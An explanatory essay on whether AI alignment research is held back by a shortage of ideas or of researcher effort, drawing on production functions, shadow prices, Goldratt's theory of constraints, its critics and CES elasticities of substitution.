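# Ideas and effort in research: can progress have a single binding constraint?

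## What ideas, effort and a binding constraint are

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether their field is short of ideas or of people to work on them. They look for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to check that the systems do. Much of their work is on supervision, which is how people can train and correct a system that is better than they are at a task.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2026, that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". John Wentworth had argued nearly the reverse in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He wrote that most newcomers settle on problems where headway is easy, and that adding more of them does little for the hard problems until somebody sees a way in. The disagreement matters in practice because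 a funder who accepts the first diagnosis will pay for salaries and computing time, while one who accepts the second will look for a few unusual people. In both diagnoses, one thing is holding the field back. Whether it makes sense to single out one thing depends on what "ideas", "effort" and "binding constraint" mean.

### Ideas and effort

An idea is a proposed question, method or explanation that somebody can spend effort on. Effort is the work of carrying ideas out, such as writing code, running experiments and checking results. An idea produces no results until someone does this work. A research agenda is a set of projects aimed at one problem.

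Effort is measured in researcher-months when people supply it and in agent-hours when AI systems do. Wen and colleagues ran nine AI agents on a single supervision problem for a total of 800 hours, at roughly $22 an hour including computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the running cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for training, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. An hour of an agent's work is unlikely to achieve exactly what an hour of a human researcher's work does.

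Ordinary speech also separates ideas from effort less cleanly than these definitions do. Chen and colleagues wrote that human researcher time still limits work on measurable alignment failures, such as deception or flattery of the user. They described researchers spending that time in a repeated cycle of proposing a method, testing it, and checking that the improvement carries over to new situations and has not reduced the model's general abilities. Proposing a method means producing an idea, so a shortage of researchers can be a shortage of effort, of ideas, or of both, and counting researchers does not show which.

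AI agents make the distinction between ideas and effort matter more in practice. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Many of them expected a middle stage of automation in which AI systems do parts of the research on their own while people set the overall direction. At that stage, ideas and effort come from different sources, so one can become abundant while the other stays scarce.

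### Directions and insights

People on the two sides often mean different things by "idea". The word can mean a research direction, which is something to try, or an insight, which changes what is worth trying. For someone who has lost their keys, "look in the coat pockets" is a direction. Remembering that the coat is still at the office is an insight, because it rules out most of the places they were going to look and puts a new one at the top of the list.

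Directions can be useful even when they are quite vague. Wen and colleagues gave their agents loosely worded directions and let them work out concrete methods as they went. In an earlier trial, they had Claude write many specific ideas beforehand. This went much worse, partly because many of the ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

An insight has to meet a higher bar. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo proposed a test: people who have made an important breakthrough should be able to explain it so that listeners readily see it as the type of idea that would be a big insight if true, even if they don't believe it solves the problem. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration easily passes. Ngo then examined the central claims of several alignment programmes and found none strong enough to solve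 the hard version of the problem at any scale. One claim was that breaking a complex task into parts makes it easier for people to supervise. Ngo had come to think that anyone evaluating something does this by default, so the real insight would have to be about how to break the task up, and Ngo saw little progress on that.

In the discussion under the essay, Ngo distinguished more sharply between researchers who have an insight that might plausibly be big enough and researchers who have very little traction but are following the best direction they can find. Both groups may say they have an idea for solving alignment.

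This line is hard to use in advance. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that insights tend to look compelling afterwards, and that many crucial steps did not look like the right type of idea at the time. In an example from Ngo's essay, Turing could have explained the whole construction of the Turing machine, and a listener could still reasonably have wondered whether it had any substance. Ngo also pointed out that big insights took months or years of further work to become mature theories, and in Darwin's case decades. So a direction may turn out to have contained an insight, which makes the insights in a field harder to count than the directions.

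Separating these two senses of "idea" makes the opening disagreement look smaller. Wen and colleagues were counting research directions, while Wentworth was asking for ways to make progress on the hardest problems, which are much closer to insights. Both diagnoses would be correct in a field that had a hundred directions waiting for staff but none that would solve its central problem if completed.

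### Production functions and marginal products

Economists have a standard vocabulary for asking which input is holding output back. A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. For a pizzeria the inputs would be dough, ovens and cooks' hours. For research one can write

progress = F(ideas, effort, other inputs),

where the other inputs might include computing power or ways of judging results. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from a little more of it while the rest stay fixed.

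OpenStax's *Production in the Short Run*, a chapter of an economics textbook, illustrates this with lumberjacks who share one two-person saw. One lumberjack fells 4 trees, two fell 10, three 12, four 13, and five also 13, so the marginal products of successive workers are 4, 6, 2, 1 and 0. The second adds more than the first because the saw works much better with a person at each end. The third can only oil the teeth or fetch water, which still helps a bit. The fifth adds nothing because the saw is already fully in use. Whether the crew is short of workers therefore depends on how many it already has.

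Progress in research is harder to count than trees. Wentworth imagines a newcomer called Bob who spends a few months working on debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Bob produces tangible results but, in Wentworth's judgement, makes no progress on any problem that matters for the outcome. Someone who counts Bob's results as progress will find that effort has a substantial marginal product, while Wentworth finds that it is roughly zero. The two could agree on every fact about Bob's work and still disagree about what limits the field, because they have different outputs in mind.

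### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A constraint is binding if loosening it would raise output, and slack if it would not. When a two-lane road narrows to one lane, the narrow stretch is the binding constraint, and adding a third lane elsewhere would not let more cars through. The shadow price of a constraint is the gain in output from one more unit of the limited input, such as the extra revenue a baker would earn from one more hour of oven time. It is zero when the constraint is slack.

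A teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates these with numbers. A small company makes slingshot kits and stone shields. A pack of kits earns 30 shekels and takes two days of gathering stones, one of smoothing them and one of delivery. A pack of shields earns 50 shekels and takes three days of gathering, two of smoothing and one of delivery. The company can sell at most four packs of kits and three of shields. Its most profitable plan is to make two packs of each, which earns 160 shekels.

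| Input | Days available | Days used in the best plan | Shadow price (shekels per extra day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Smoothing | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Delivery | 5 | 4 | 0 |

With an eleventh day of gathering, the company would switch to four packs of kits and one of shields and earn 170. A sixth day of delivery would add nothing to earnings, since one of the five is already idle. Two of the three inputs are binding here, and by the same amount. The definition of a binding constraint allows more than one.

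A shadow price also holds only over a limited range, because it measures the effect of a small change from the current position. After the eleventh day of gathering, more gathering adds nothing, because the company has reached the limit of what it can sell in kits and has no smoothing time to spare for shields. The price of 10 for smoothing stops applying after half a day, when sales of shields reach their limit.

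### What "limited by X" claims

The claim that an agenda is limited by X, taken strictly, has two parts:

1. With everything else unchanged, a little more X would speed up progress.
2. With everything else unchanged, a little more of any other single input would not.

If X is the single binding constraint, X has a positive shadow price and every other input has a shadow price of zero. People who call something the bottleneck usually argue that more of it would help, but leave unstated that more of any other input would not, which is what makes it the single limit. At the slingshot company, more gathering time would help, but so would more smoothing time, so neither is the single limit.

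A simple case that satisfies both conditions is a research agenda in which every idea takes exactly six researcher-months to carry out and is worth nothing until it is finished. With 10 ideas and 24 researcher-months, researchers can finish four projects. An eleventh idea would add nothing, but six more months would allow a fifth project, so effort is the single binding constraint. With 90 researcher-months, they can finish all ten projects with months left over, so ideas are the binding constraint. With exactly 60, adding either input alone does nothing, so neither is the binding constraint. Two inputs can never both be the single binding constraint, because each would break the second condition for the other.

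This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a production function would have to look like for exactly one input to meet both conditions. That depends largely on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The second is whether any real research agenda is like that. The result in the example depended entirely on the fixed six months, and real projects rarely have such a fixed number.

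A looser use of the same language avoids some of this trouble. Chemists speak of the rate-limiting step of a reaction that has several steps. The dictionary of chemical terms published by IUPAC, the international chemistry body, defines this under *rate-controlling step* as the step whose rate constant affects the overall rate strongly, and more than any other step's does, so the other steps may matter too. Many people who call ideas or researchers the bottleneck probably mean something like this. The weaker claim is easier to satisfy, but less follows from it. If ideas merely matter most, money spent on effort still buys progress. The claim also needs a common measure, because ranking ideas above effort requires deciding how many researcher-months to compare with one idea. Cost is the obvious choice only if money can buy ideas.

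### The period and the unit

The answer can depend on the length of time considered. Economists call the period in which at least one input is fixed the short run, and the period in which all inputs can vary the long run. In OpenStax's example, a pizzeria owner has to make do with the current building until the lease expires, and can then move to a larger one. Over a month, an alignment team has a fixed number of trained people, so an extra idea may have to wait. Over ten years, it can recruit and train more people, who may come up with ideas of their own, so both inputs can grow. A shortage of researchers could therefore be the constraint over a month but not over a decade. Wen and colleagues moved between periods in a single post, first describing human researchers as the present bottleneck and then arguing that the bottleneck is shifting to the design of evaluations, the tests by which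 automated researchers can tell whether a method works.

The binding constraint also depends on whether we consider a project, an agenda or a field. A single project usually has its idea already, so it tends to look short of effort. An agenda can run short of ideas for projects worth starting. A field contains many agendas, which may have different constraints.

Suppose each idea still takes six months to pursue, and that one agenda has 2 ideas and 30 researcher-months while another has 10 ideas and 24 researcher-months. The first finishes two projects with 18 months to spare, and the second finishes four. The first is limited only by ideas and the second only by effort, so the field has two limits. An extra idea in the first agenda would add a project, and so would six extra months in the second. If the idle researchers can move to the second agenda, their 18 months produce three more projects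 there. Every month in the field is then in use, and effort is the single limit again. Whether a field has one constraint or several can therefore depend on how easily its researchers can change subject.

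## The view that research has one bottleneck at a time

The best-known argument for looking for a single limit comes from manufacturing. Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who became a management consultant, argued in his theory of constraints that a very small number of constraints set the output of a whole system, so managers should concentrate on those and stop trying to improve everything else. If alignment research works like this, then at any given time either ideas or effort is usually the constraint, and money spent on the other produces no progress.

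### The factory in *The Goal*

Goldratt first presented the theory in a novel, *The Goal* (1984), written with Cox. Its main character, Alex Rogo, has three months to save a failing factory and gets advice from Jonah, a former physics professor. Martin retells their first conversation in a study guide to one of Goldratt's later books. Rogo is proud of new robots that have raised productivity by 36%. Jonah asks whether the plant now ships even one more product a day, whether Rogo has laid anybody off, and whether inventories have gone down. Rogo answers no to all three. The robots make parts faster, but the rest of the factory can't use them any faster.

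Rogo works out why on a hike with a scout troop. The boys walk in single file, and the troop can only move as fast as Herbie, the slowest of them. When the boys in front speed up, the line gets longer. Lightening Herbie's pack makes the whole troop faster. In *Then Why Did We Buy the NCX-10?*, Stevenson (2012) compares a factory to this line of scouts because the slowest part of the factory sets its pace.

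One of the slow elements in Rogo's factory is its most modern machine, the NCX-10. It does the work of three older types of machine and takes 10 minutes on a typical part, while the older machines took 14 minutes in total (2, 8 and 4). But the factory used to have two machines of the first type, five of the second and three of the third, so even the slowest stage could process 37.5 of these parts an hour, compared with 6 for the single NCX-10. The factory bought the NCX-10 because it was the cheapest way to make each part.

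Jonah then asks what an hour of the machine's time costs. The accountant says $32.50. Jonah disagrees, because the factory cannot ship its products without parts from this machine, so when the machine stops, the factory in effect stops too. The factory costs about $1.6 million a month to run and the machine is available for about 585 hours a month, so an hour of its time costs $2,735. By that calculation, leaving it idle for a half-hour break costs well over a thousand dollars.

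By the same reasoning, an hour saved anywhere else is worthless. Speeding up a machine that feeds the bottleneck only adds to the pile of parts waiting there, and a faster machine after the bottleneck just sits idle for longer. Someone who applied this to an alignment team with plenty of ideas and too few researchers would conclude that a week of brainstorming was worthless, however good the ideas.

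### The five focusing steps

Goldratt turned the argument into a routine:

1. Identify the system's constraint or constraints.
2. Exploit them, which means getting as much as possible out of them as they are, for example by never leaving them idle.
3. Subordinate everything else, by running the other parts of the system at the pace the constraint needs.
4. Elevate the constraints by adding capacity, such as a second machine.
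5. If this removes a constraint, go back to step 1, and don't let old habits become the new constraint.

Blackstone (2001), in *Theory of constraints*, applies these steps to a simple production line. Its six stations can process 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 widgets an hour. At first, customers buy only 8 an hour, so the market is the constraint and buying faster machines would waste money. The company hires a salesperson, and demand rises to 12. Station 4 is now the constraint, because it can process only 10. The company should feed material into the line at 10 an hour, even though this leaves station 1 idle a third of the time. If managers kept matching production to demand, as they rightly did before, two unfinished widgets an hour would pile up.

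The search for the bottleneck has to restart because each improvement helps only until output reaches the next limit. Suppose the company adds a machine to bring station 4 up to 14 an hour. Output rises only to 12, because station 2 can't handle more than that and customers won't buy more. In the same way, a research agenda short of researchers gains from each new hire only until every idea has somebody working on it.

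The routine seems to help in practice. Blackstone reports that Kent Moore Cabinets, a Texas manufacturer, adopted Goldratt's scheduling method in 1989 and increased its sales from $6 million to $10 million within a year with the same 120 employees. One company's results are weak evidence that the method caused the growth, but they fit the claim that factories often have a lot of capacity they could use without buying anything.

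### At least one constraint

Many summaries of the theory go further than Goldratt did. The TOC Institute's *Theory of Constraints (TOC) of Dr. Eliyahu Goldratt*, for example, says that every chain has exactly one weakest link. Goldratt claimed that a system has at least one constraint and very few in total. Rogo's factory has two, the NCX-10 and the furnaces that heat-treat metal parts.

Blackstone gives the usual argument for "at least one": a business with no constraint would make infinite profit, and no business does. This proves that something limits output, but not that there is a single thing whose increase would raise it. Suppose the company had brought station 4 up to exactly 12 an hour. Station 2, station 4 and the market would then all stop at 12, and selling a thirteenth widget an hour would require expanding all three.

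Goldratt and Cox also define a bottleneck as any resource whose capacity is no greater than the demand on it. This is looser than the definition of a binding constraint, because a resource can meet it without limiting the system's output. Before the upgrade, station 2 could process 12 widgets an hour and customers wanted 12, so it counted as a bottleneck. But its shadow price was zero, because station 4 could process only 10.

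### Inputs in fixed proportions

The mathematics behind the scout troop is a production function with strict complements, which economists also call a Leontief function after the economist Wassily Leontief. The agenda in which every idea takes six researcher-months is an example. If a part-finished project now counts in proportion to the work done, then

projects = the smaller of (ideas) and (researcher-months ÷ 6).

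With 10 ideas and 30 months, researchers complete 5 projects. One more month would add 1/6 of a project, while one more idea would add nothing. Multiplying the 30 months by 1/6 gives 5, so the months account for the entire output. Jonah's accounting likewise assigns all the value of the system to its bottleneck.

At the balanced point of 10 ideas and 60 months, adding only ideas or only months wouldn't increase output, but losing an idea would reduce it by a whole project, and losing a month would reduce it by a sixth of one. The shadow prices are no longer unique here. If an idea is worth *u* and a month is worth *v*, any nonnegative values that satisfy *u* + 6*v* = 1 account for the output equally well. These values can put all the value on ideas, all of it on months, or some on each, so there is no fact about which input is "the" constraint at this point.

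Exact balance between effort and ideas need not be a fluke, because people choose how much of each to supply. A sensible manager adds whichever input is scarce until it stops being scarce, which leads to the balanced point. So a defender of the single bottleneck can't dismiss balance as a coincidence just because effort is the limit at 59 months and ideas are the limit at 61. Dan Trietsch, an operations researcher and one of the theory's harshest critics, made this objection about factories. In *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)* (2004), he pointed out that Goldratt told managers not to balance their factories, yet anyone who repeats step 4 will gradually balance theirs. The better a research agenda's funders are at following step 4, the less sense it makes to ask what its one bottleneck is.

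### A choice between kinds of project

Fixed proportions are also a strong assumption. Suppose the agenda can choose between two kinds of project of equal value. A theoretical project takes 2 ideas and 2 researcher-months, and an empirical project takes 1 idea and 6 researcher-months. The agenda has 10 ideas and 40 months. If *T* is the number of theoretical projects and *E* the number of empirical ones, the aim is to make *T* + *E* as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

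- ideas: 2*T* + *E* ≤ 10
- months: 2*T* + 6*E* ≤ 40

Doing only theoretical projects would use up the ideas after 5 projects and leave 30 months unused. Doing only empirical projects would use up the months after 6⅔ projects and leave 3⅓ ideas unused. The best plan is 2 theoretical and 6 empirical projects, a total of 8, which uses all the ideas and all the months.

The limits on ideas and months both bind. With 5 more ideas, three theoretical projects could replace one empirical project, a gain of 2 projects, so each extra idea adds 0.4 of a project. With 10 more months, two empirical projects could replace one theoretical project, a gain of 1, so each extra month adds 0.1. At these rates, the 10 ideas account for 4 of the 8 projects and the 40 months for the other 4.

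Under fixed proportions, an extra month is useless once the ideas run out. When researchers can choose between projects, they can use extra months by shifting towards projects that need fewer ideas, or extra ideas by shifting towards projects that need fewer months. In this example, an extra idea is worth as much as four extra months.

With 10 ideas throughout, the single bottleneck survives only at the extremes:

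| Researcher-months | Projects if all are empirical | Projects with both kinds | Value of one more idea (both kinds) | Value of one more month (both kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Both limits bind when between 10 and 60 months of effort are available. Below 10, effort is so scarce that the agenda should include only theoretical projects, and some ideas go unused. Above 60, it should include only empirical projects, and some of the months go unused.

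The result also depends on how much the two kinds of project are worth. With 10 ideas and 40 months, both limits bind as long as a theoretical project is worth more than a third of an empirical one and less than twice as much. Below that range, the agenda should include only empirical projects, and effort is the single constraint. Above it, the agenda should include only theoretical projects, and ideas are the single constraint. So two people could agree on how many ideas and researchers an agenda has and how much of each a project takes, and still disagree about the bottleneck because one values theory more.

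### How many limits bind

Problems like this one, in which both the total to be maximised and the limits are simple sums, are called linear programmes. Leaving aside ties, the number of binding limits equals the number of different activities in the best plan. The slingshot company, for example, made two products and had two binding limits. Research therefore has a single bottleneck when the best plan is to specialise in one kind of project, and researchers who have good reason to run several kinds at once should expect several bottlenecks.

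The best plan normally needs no more kinds of project than there are limited resources. If only ideas and months are limited, it needs at most two kinds, even if there are a hundred to choose from. Having more to choose from still matters, because the best pair changes as the quantities of ideas and months change. With many kinds available, the value of an extra month falls in many small steps instead of dropping suddenly.

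This causes trouble for the five steps when a factory makes several products. In *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems*, Hsu and Chung (1998) describe a plant with four products and seven machines, each with 2,400 minutes available. Meeting all the demand would overload five of the machines, and machine B has the worst shortage, at 1,050 minutes. The single-bottleneck method ranks the products by how much money each earns per minute on machine B and fills B's time in that order. The resulting plan is impossible because it needs 500 more minutes than machine A has and 550 more than machine D has.

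Linear programming gives a workable plan that earns about $11,873. Machines A, B and D are all full, and one product has reached the most that customers will buy, so there are four binding limits for four products, as the rule predicts. An extra minute is worth about $3.87 on machine A but only about $0.53 on machine B (these are the machines' shadow prices). The machine with the biggest shortage is not the one where more capacity would help most. In research, likewise, a long list of ideas with nobody to work on them doesn't show that hiring is the best use of money.

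Defenders have two replies. The first is that the method can be repaired, as Hsu and Chung themselves showed. Once the plant has dealt with the worst overload, their procedure looks for the next worst, recalculates what each product earns, and continues until no machine is overloaded. In their example it matched a standard linear-programming method at every iteration. But the repaired method tracks several constraints at once, so it keeps the five steps only by giving up the single bottleneck. The second reply is that Goldratt's approach is more useful to managers than linear programming, which Hsu and Chung still believed. They also report an earlier argument by Luebbe and Finch that Goldratt's approach gives more specific guidance, because it shows managers what each product earns per minute of the constraint.

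*The Process Of Change*, on the practitioners' website A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, replies instead that critics have misunderstood the chain. Each chain has one weakest link, but a system contains many chains. In its example, two production processes make six products, and each product is its own chain. Some of these chains share a weakest link, so the system has four constraints at once. It also notes that Goldratt originally wrote "constraints" in the plural and only later put the "s" in brackets, to allow for systems with just one.

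This is a fair reading of Goldratt, but it makes the theory less helpful for the question about research. If each project is a chain, the fact that every project has a weakest link implies almost nothing about the agenda as a whole. One project may need a statistician and another a better hypothesis.

### Random variation

Trietsch's main objection applies even where inputs come in fixed proportions. The claim that an hour saved away from the bottleneck is a "mirage" assumes that capacities are steady and that jobs never clash. Trietsch thought this was never the case. Workers fall ill, machines break down and orders change, so the slowest part of the system may differ from one week to the next.

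Even if each year has exactly one bottleneck, someone who has to decide on hiring before knowing which it will be should put a positive value on both ideas and researcher time. Suppose a team has 60 researcher-months every year, and each project takes 1 idea and 6 months. The team has 8 ideas in half of all years and 12 in the other half, and unused ideas go stale at the end of the year. It completes 8 projects in a poor year, when ideas are the bottleneck, and 10 in a rich year, when time is. One more idea every year would add a whole project in each poor year, or half a project a year on average. One more month every year would add a sixth of a project in each rich year, or a twelfth of a project a year on average.

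Goldratt recommends keeping a buffer against variation. If the team in the example can save its 2 spare ideas from a rich year, it can do 10 projects in the poor year that follows, and researchers' time is the limit in both years. Blackstone describes how factories do this by keeping a stock of parts in front of the constraint and enough spare capacity at the other stations to rebuild the stock after a breakdown.

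Trietsch replied that buffers can cost more than they are worth. In a standard model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, at the same average rate as a machine can process them. Room for 19 jobs keeps the machine busy 95% of the time, room for 99 keeps it busy 99% of the time, and room for 999 keeps it busy 99.9% of the time. The last 900 places raise output by less than one per cent, so a manager who insists that the bottleneck must never be idle will waste a lot of money.

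He proposed asking how often each resource is the bottleneck, which he called its criticality. His rule of thumb is that a resource's criticality should roughly equal its share of the value of the whole system. Suppose a group of machines makes up $1 million of a system worth $2.5 million. If those machines are always the bottleneck, spending $10,000 to expand the group by 1% could raise the value of the system's output by 1%, or $25,000. If they are the bottleneck only 40% of the time, the expected gain is $10,000, which just covers the cost. Expensive resources should therefore often be the bottleneck and cheap ones rarely, but no resource should be the bottleneck all the time.

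Under Trietsch's rule, a backlog of research ideas isn't necessarily a sign that a field should hire. Research directions often take little effort to come up with, while researchers are expensive to employ. Where that is true, an efficient field would have more directions than people most of the time, as Wen and colleagues describe, and the surplus would be a sensible buffer. The argument doesn't extend to insights, which nobody knows how to produce easily.

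A bottleneck can seem to have moved when the real problem is how work is prioritized. After Rogo's team improves its two bottlenecks, parts start running short elsewhere, and the staff think they have found new bottlenecks. According to LitCharts' chapter summary of *The Goal*, the team had told machinists to give priority to parts for the bottlenecks, so they never got round to the others. The machines had enough capacity, but the priority rule caused a shortage. Similarly, if a research group's senior researchers review only the most fashionable projects, others will stall, and the group will seem to have too few senior researchers.

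In a later version of the critique, Trietsch (2005) still called the theory a useful heuristic for focusing attention, with an impressive track record. This seems about right, since asking what is holding things up now is a good habit for a manager, even if the answer is sometimes two things or changes from month to month.

### From factories to research

Factory managers have one large advantage over research groups, because they know in advance which machines a part has to pass through and roughly how long it will spend on each. Even so, Rogo's team can't find its bottlenecks by calculation, because the factory's records are out of date. The team finds them by asking the staff which parts are always late and by looking for the biggest pile of unfinished work.

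Research groups can look for piles too. A long list of untested ideas suggests a shortage of effort, and researchers with nothing promising to do suggest a shortage of ideas. But Jonah also asks two questions about the pile in front of the furnaces: do all these parts need heat treatment, and will customers buy the products they go into? A factory can look up the answers, but a research group often has to spend much of the six months an idea would take before it can tell whether the idea is worth that time. Counting ideas that won't work, like many of those that Wen and colleagues had Claude write in advance, would exaggerate the shortage of effort.

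Jonah also advises the factory to inspect parts before they reach the bottleneck, since scrapping a part afterwards wastes the time the bottleneck spent on it. This advice carries over fairly well to research. If researchers' time is scarce, a quick test that weeds out half of the bad ideas saves a lot of it. The amount saved depends on whether anyone can design a quick test that doesn't also weed out the good ideas.

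Goldratt accepted that his methods would not work everywhere. *Standing on the shoulders of Giants* (Goldratt, 2006) distinguishes general concepts from their applications in particular settings. Toyota's production system is an application, and it assumes, among other things, that products and processes stay much the same for a long time. Hitachi Tool Engineering, which has to launch new cutting tools every six months, tried repeatedly to adopt it and failed. By this standard, research is an even harder setting, because a good result may change what the next step is. The general concept of finding whatever limits the whole system might still be useful, but the detailed scheduling rules probably won't be.

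Project management is the closest Goldratt's followers have come to research. A project has no production line, so they needed a different kind of constraint. According to TOCICO, the theory's certification body, it became the "critical chain", the longest path of activities that have to wait for one another or for the same people. Finishing a task early doesn't bring the project's end date forward if the task isn't on this path. The method requires a list of the tasks and what each depends on. That is realistic for building a bridge and for some experiments, such as repeating a known test on a new model, but much less so for finding out why a supervision method fails.

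*Some constraints on the theory of constraints* (Pinto, 1999) questioned another of the theory's assumptions, that the people on a project work only on that project. Researchers often work on several. If a faster analysis tool saves one of them a week on a project that is waiting for something else, they can spend that week on another project. The more freely researchers can move between projects, the less often time saved outside the bottleneck is wasted.

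The fifth step is also harder in research. Pretorius argued in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps* that even in business, the steps don't make clear when to move from one to the next. A factory that fixes a bottleneck sees its shipments rise within weeks, but an alignment group that doubles its staff might wait years to find out whether its progress has sped up, and by then the bottleneck may have moved. Some researchers expect it to keep moving back and forth between ideas and effort.

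Finally, ideas and researchers differ from parts and machines in ways that affect the mathematics. A part goes into one product, but several projects can use the same idea, so a fixed ratio of one idea to one project will often be wrong. When Blackstone leaves station 1 idle a third of the time, the company loses nothing, since the extra widgets would only have piled up. But researchers who have run out of good ideas can read, repeat old experiments or try something that probably won't work. Unlike a machine's idle time, their spare time is valuable if this sometimes leads to a new idea.

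## The view that every input limits progress at once

If researchers who have run out of good ideas can still do something useful, and an agenda short of researchers can still gain a little from a better idea, then the marginal product of each input falls when the other is scarce but never reaches zero. Every input then limits progress at once, and strictly speaking there is no single binding constraint. The gain from adding more of an input still depends heavily on how well one input can substitute for another.

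### The CES production function

Economists usually study this with a formula that Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced in 1961, as Biddle (2020) recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. For ideas *I* and effort *L*, it is

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

*Y* is progress, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of ideas. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If effort becomes 1% cheaper relative to ideas, the cheapest way to make the same progress uses about σ% more effort per idea. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", where "constant" means that σ stays the same whatever the amounts of the two inputs. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, which economists call constant returns to scale.

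Three special cases, which Acemoglu (2017) lists in *Economic Growth Lecture 12*, cover the whole range:

- At σ = 0, the inputs are strict complements, like the scouts walking in single file. With suitable units, *Y* is the smaller of *I* and *L*.
- At σ = 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *I*^a · *L*^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function. A 1% increase in ideas always adds about *a*% to progress.
- At σ = ∞, the inputs are perfect substitutes and *Y* = *aI* + (1 − *a*)*L*. A unit of one input can always replace a fixed amount of the other.

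### One agenda under different values of σ

Suppose we count ideas in batches of ten and effort in blocks of 60 researcher-months, which is what ten ideas need at six months each. An agenda with one batch of ideas and four blocks of effort (*I* = 1, *L* = 4) has four times the effort its ideas would need if the proportions were fixed. We give the two inputs equal weight (*a* = 0.5).

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

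Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/L) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6.

Doubling effort halves the 0.125, so progress rises to 1.78, a gain of 11%. Doubling ideas halves the 0.5, which raises progress to 2.67, a gain of 67%. Unlimited effort would only remove the 0.125, so progress can never pass 2 without more ideas.

| σ | Progress now | Gain from doubling effort | Gain from doubling ideas | Progress with unlimited effort |
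|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 11% | 67% | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 41% | 41% | no limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 63% | 30% | no limit |
| ∞ | 2.5 | 80% | 20% | no limit |

Ideas are the scarcer input in every row, but doubling them helps more than doubling effort only when σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other easily, so most of the progress comes from the plentiful input and doubling that one helps more. To show that ideas limit an agenda, one therefore has to argue that σ is below 1 as well as that the agenda has few ideas and many researchers.

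The comparison uses equal percentage increases, so doubling effort means adding four blocks, while doubling ideas means adding one batch. Per unit, a small addition of ideas is worth more than the same addition of effort in all three middle rows: 16 times as much at σ = 0.5, 4 times at σ = 1, and twice at σ = 2. At σ = 2, which input looks like the bottleneck therefore depends on the measure used.

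The formula also implies that neither input is essential when σ is above 1, as Stern (2008) points out in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*. At σ = 2, the agenda's four blocks of effort would produce progress of 1 with no ideas at all. This makes little sense if effort means carrying out ideas, so σ can't really be above 1 for every combination of the two. It might still be above 1 for an agenda that already has plenty of ideas and could do more with each of them. Economists assume a constant σ mostly because it is convenient.

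### Two meanings of "complements"

People often say that ideas and effort are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Economists call such inputs q-complements. They also call inputs complements, or "gross complements", when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but only gross complements produce bottlenecks.

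In the example, doubling effort raises the marginal product of ideas from 1.28 to 1.58 at σ = 0.5, from 1 to 1.41 at σ = 1, and from 0.75 to 0.96 at σ = 2, so ideas and effort are q-complements in all three cases. Stern notes that this must be true when there are only two inputs and constant returns. Doubling both inputs leaves the marginal product of ideas unchanged. Doubling ideas alone lowers it, because of diminishing returns, so doubling effort alone must raise it. In *The Elasticities of Complementarity and Substitution*, Broer (2004) measures the effect with an elasticity of complementarity, which here is 1/σ and therefore always positive.

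Good ideas can make new researchers far more productive without making it pointless to hire before the ideas arrive. At σ = 2, for example, new researchers achieve far more on an agenda with good ideas, but doubling effort still adds 63% to progress with no new ideas. Hiring first would be pointless only if σ were well below 1, and the observation that good ideas make researchers more productive is no evidence of that.

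The debate over whether AI systems could speed up AI research by themselves concerns the second meaning. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the CES function to AI companies, with computing power and intellectual work as the inputs. They imagine an AI system that can replace human researchers, running in ever more copies on a fixed amount of hardware. However many copies there are, the hardware available for experiments puts a ceiling on the combined research effort if σ is below 1, but not if σ is 1 or more. Their two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

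Inputs can also fail to be q-complements if returns to scale diminish. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising the whole CES expression to a power λ of at most 1, since twice as many researchers working in parallel may not make twice the progress. Ideas and effort are then q-complements only when σ is below 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.4, the threshold is about 1.67, so at σ = 2 an extra researcher would make an extra idea slightly less valuable. This could happen in a field where many groups are pursuing the same few results.

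### What a careful funder would do

As with fixed proportions, funders partly control the quantities of ideas and effort. A funder who wants the most progress for a budget should keep moving money to whichever input adds more progress per dollar. Since each extra unit of an input adds less as its quantity grows, the shifting stops when the last dollar spent on ideas adds as much as the last dollar spent on effort.

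Suppose that, for the agenda at σ = 0.5, a block of effort costs $1 million and a batch of ideas costs $4 million, perhaps spent on workshops and on paying people to think without a fixed project. The agenda's inputs then cost $8 million. At the current marginal products, another $1 million would add about 0.32 to progress if spent on ideas and 0.08 if spent on effort, so the funder has bought too much effort. The best use of the $8 million is 1⅓ batches of ideas and 2⅔ blocks of effort, which raises progress from 1.6 to 1.78. Another $1 million would then add about 0.22 whichever input it was spent on.

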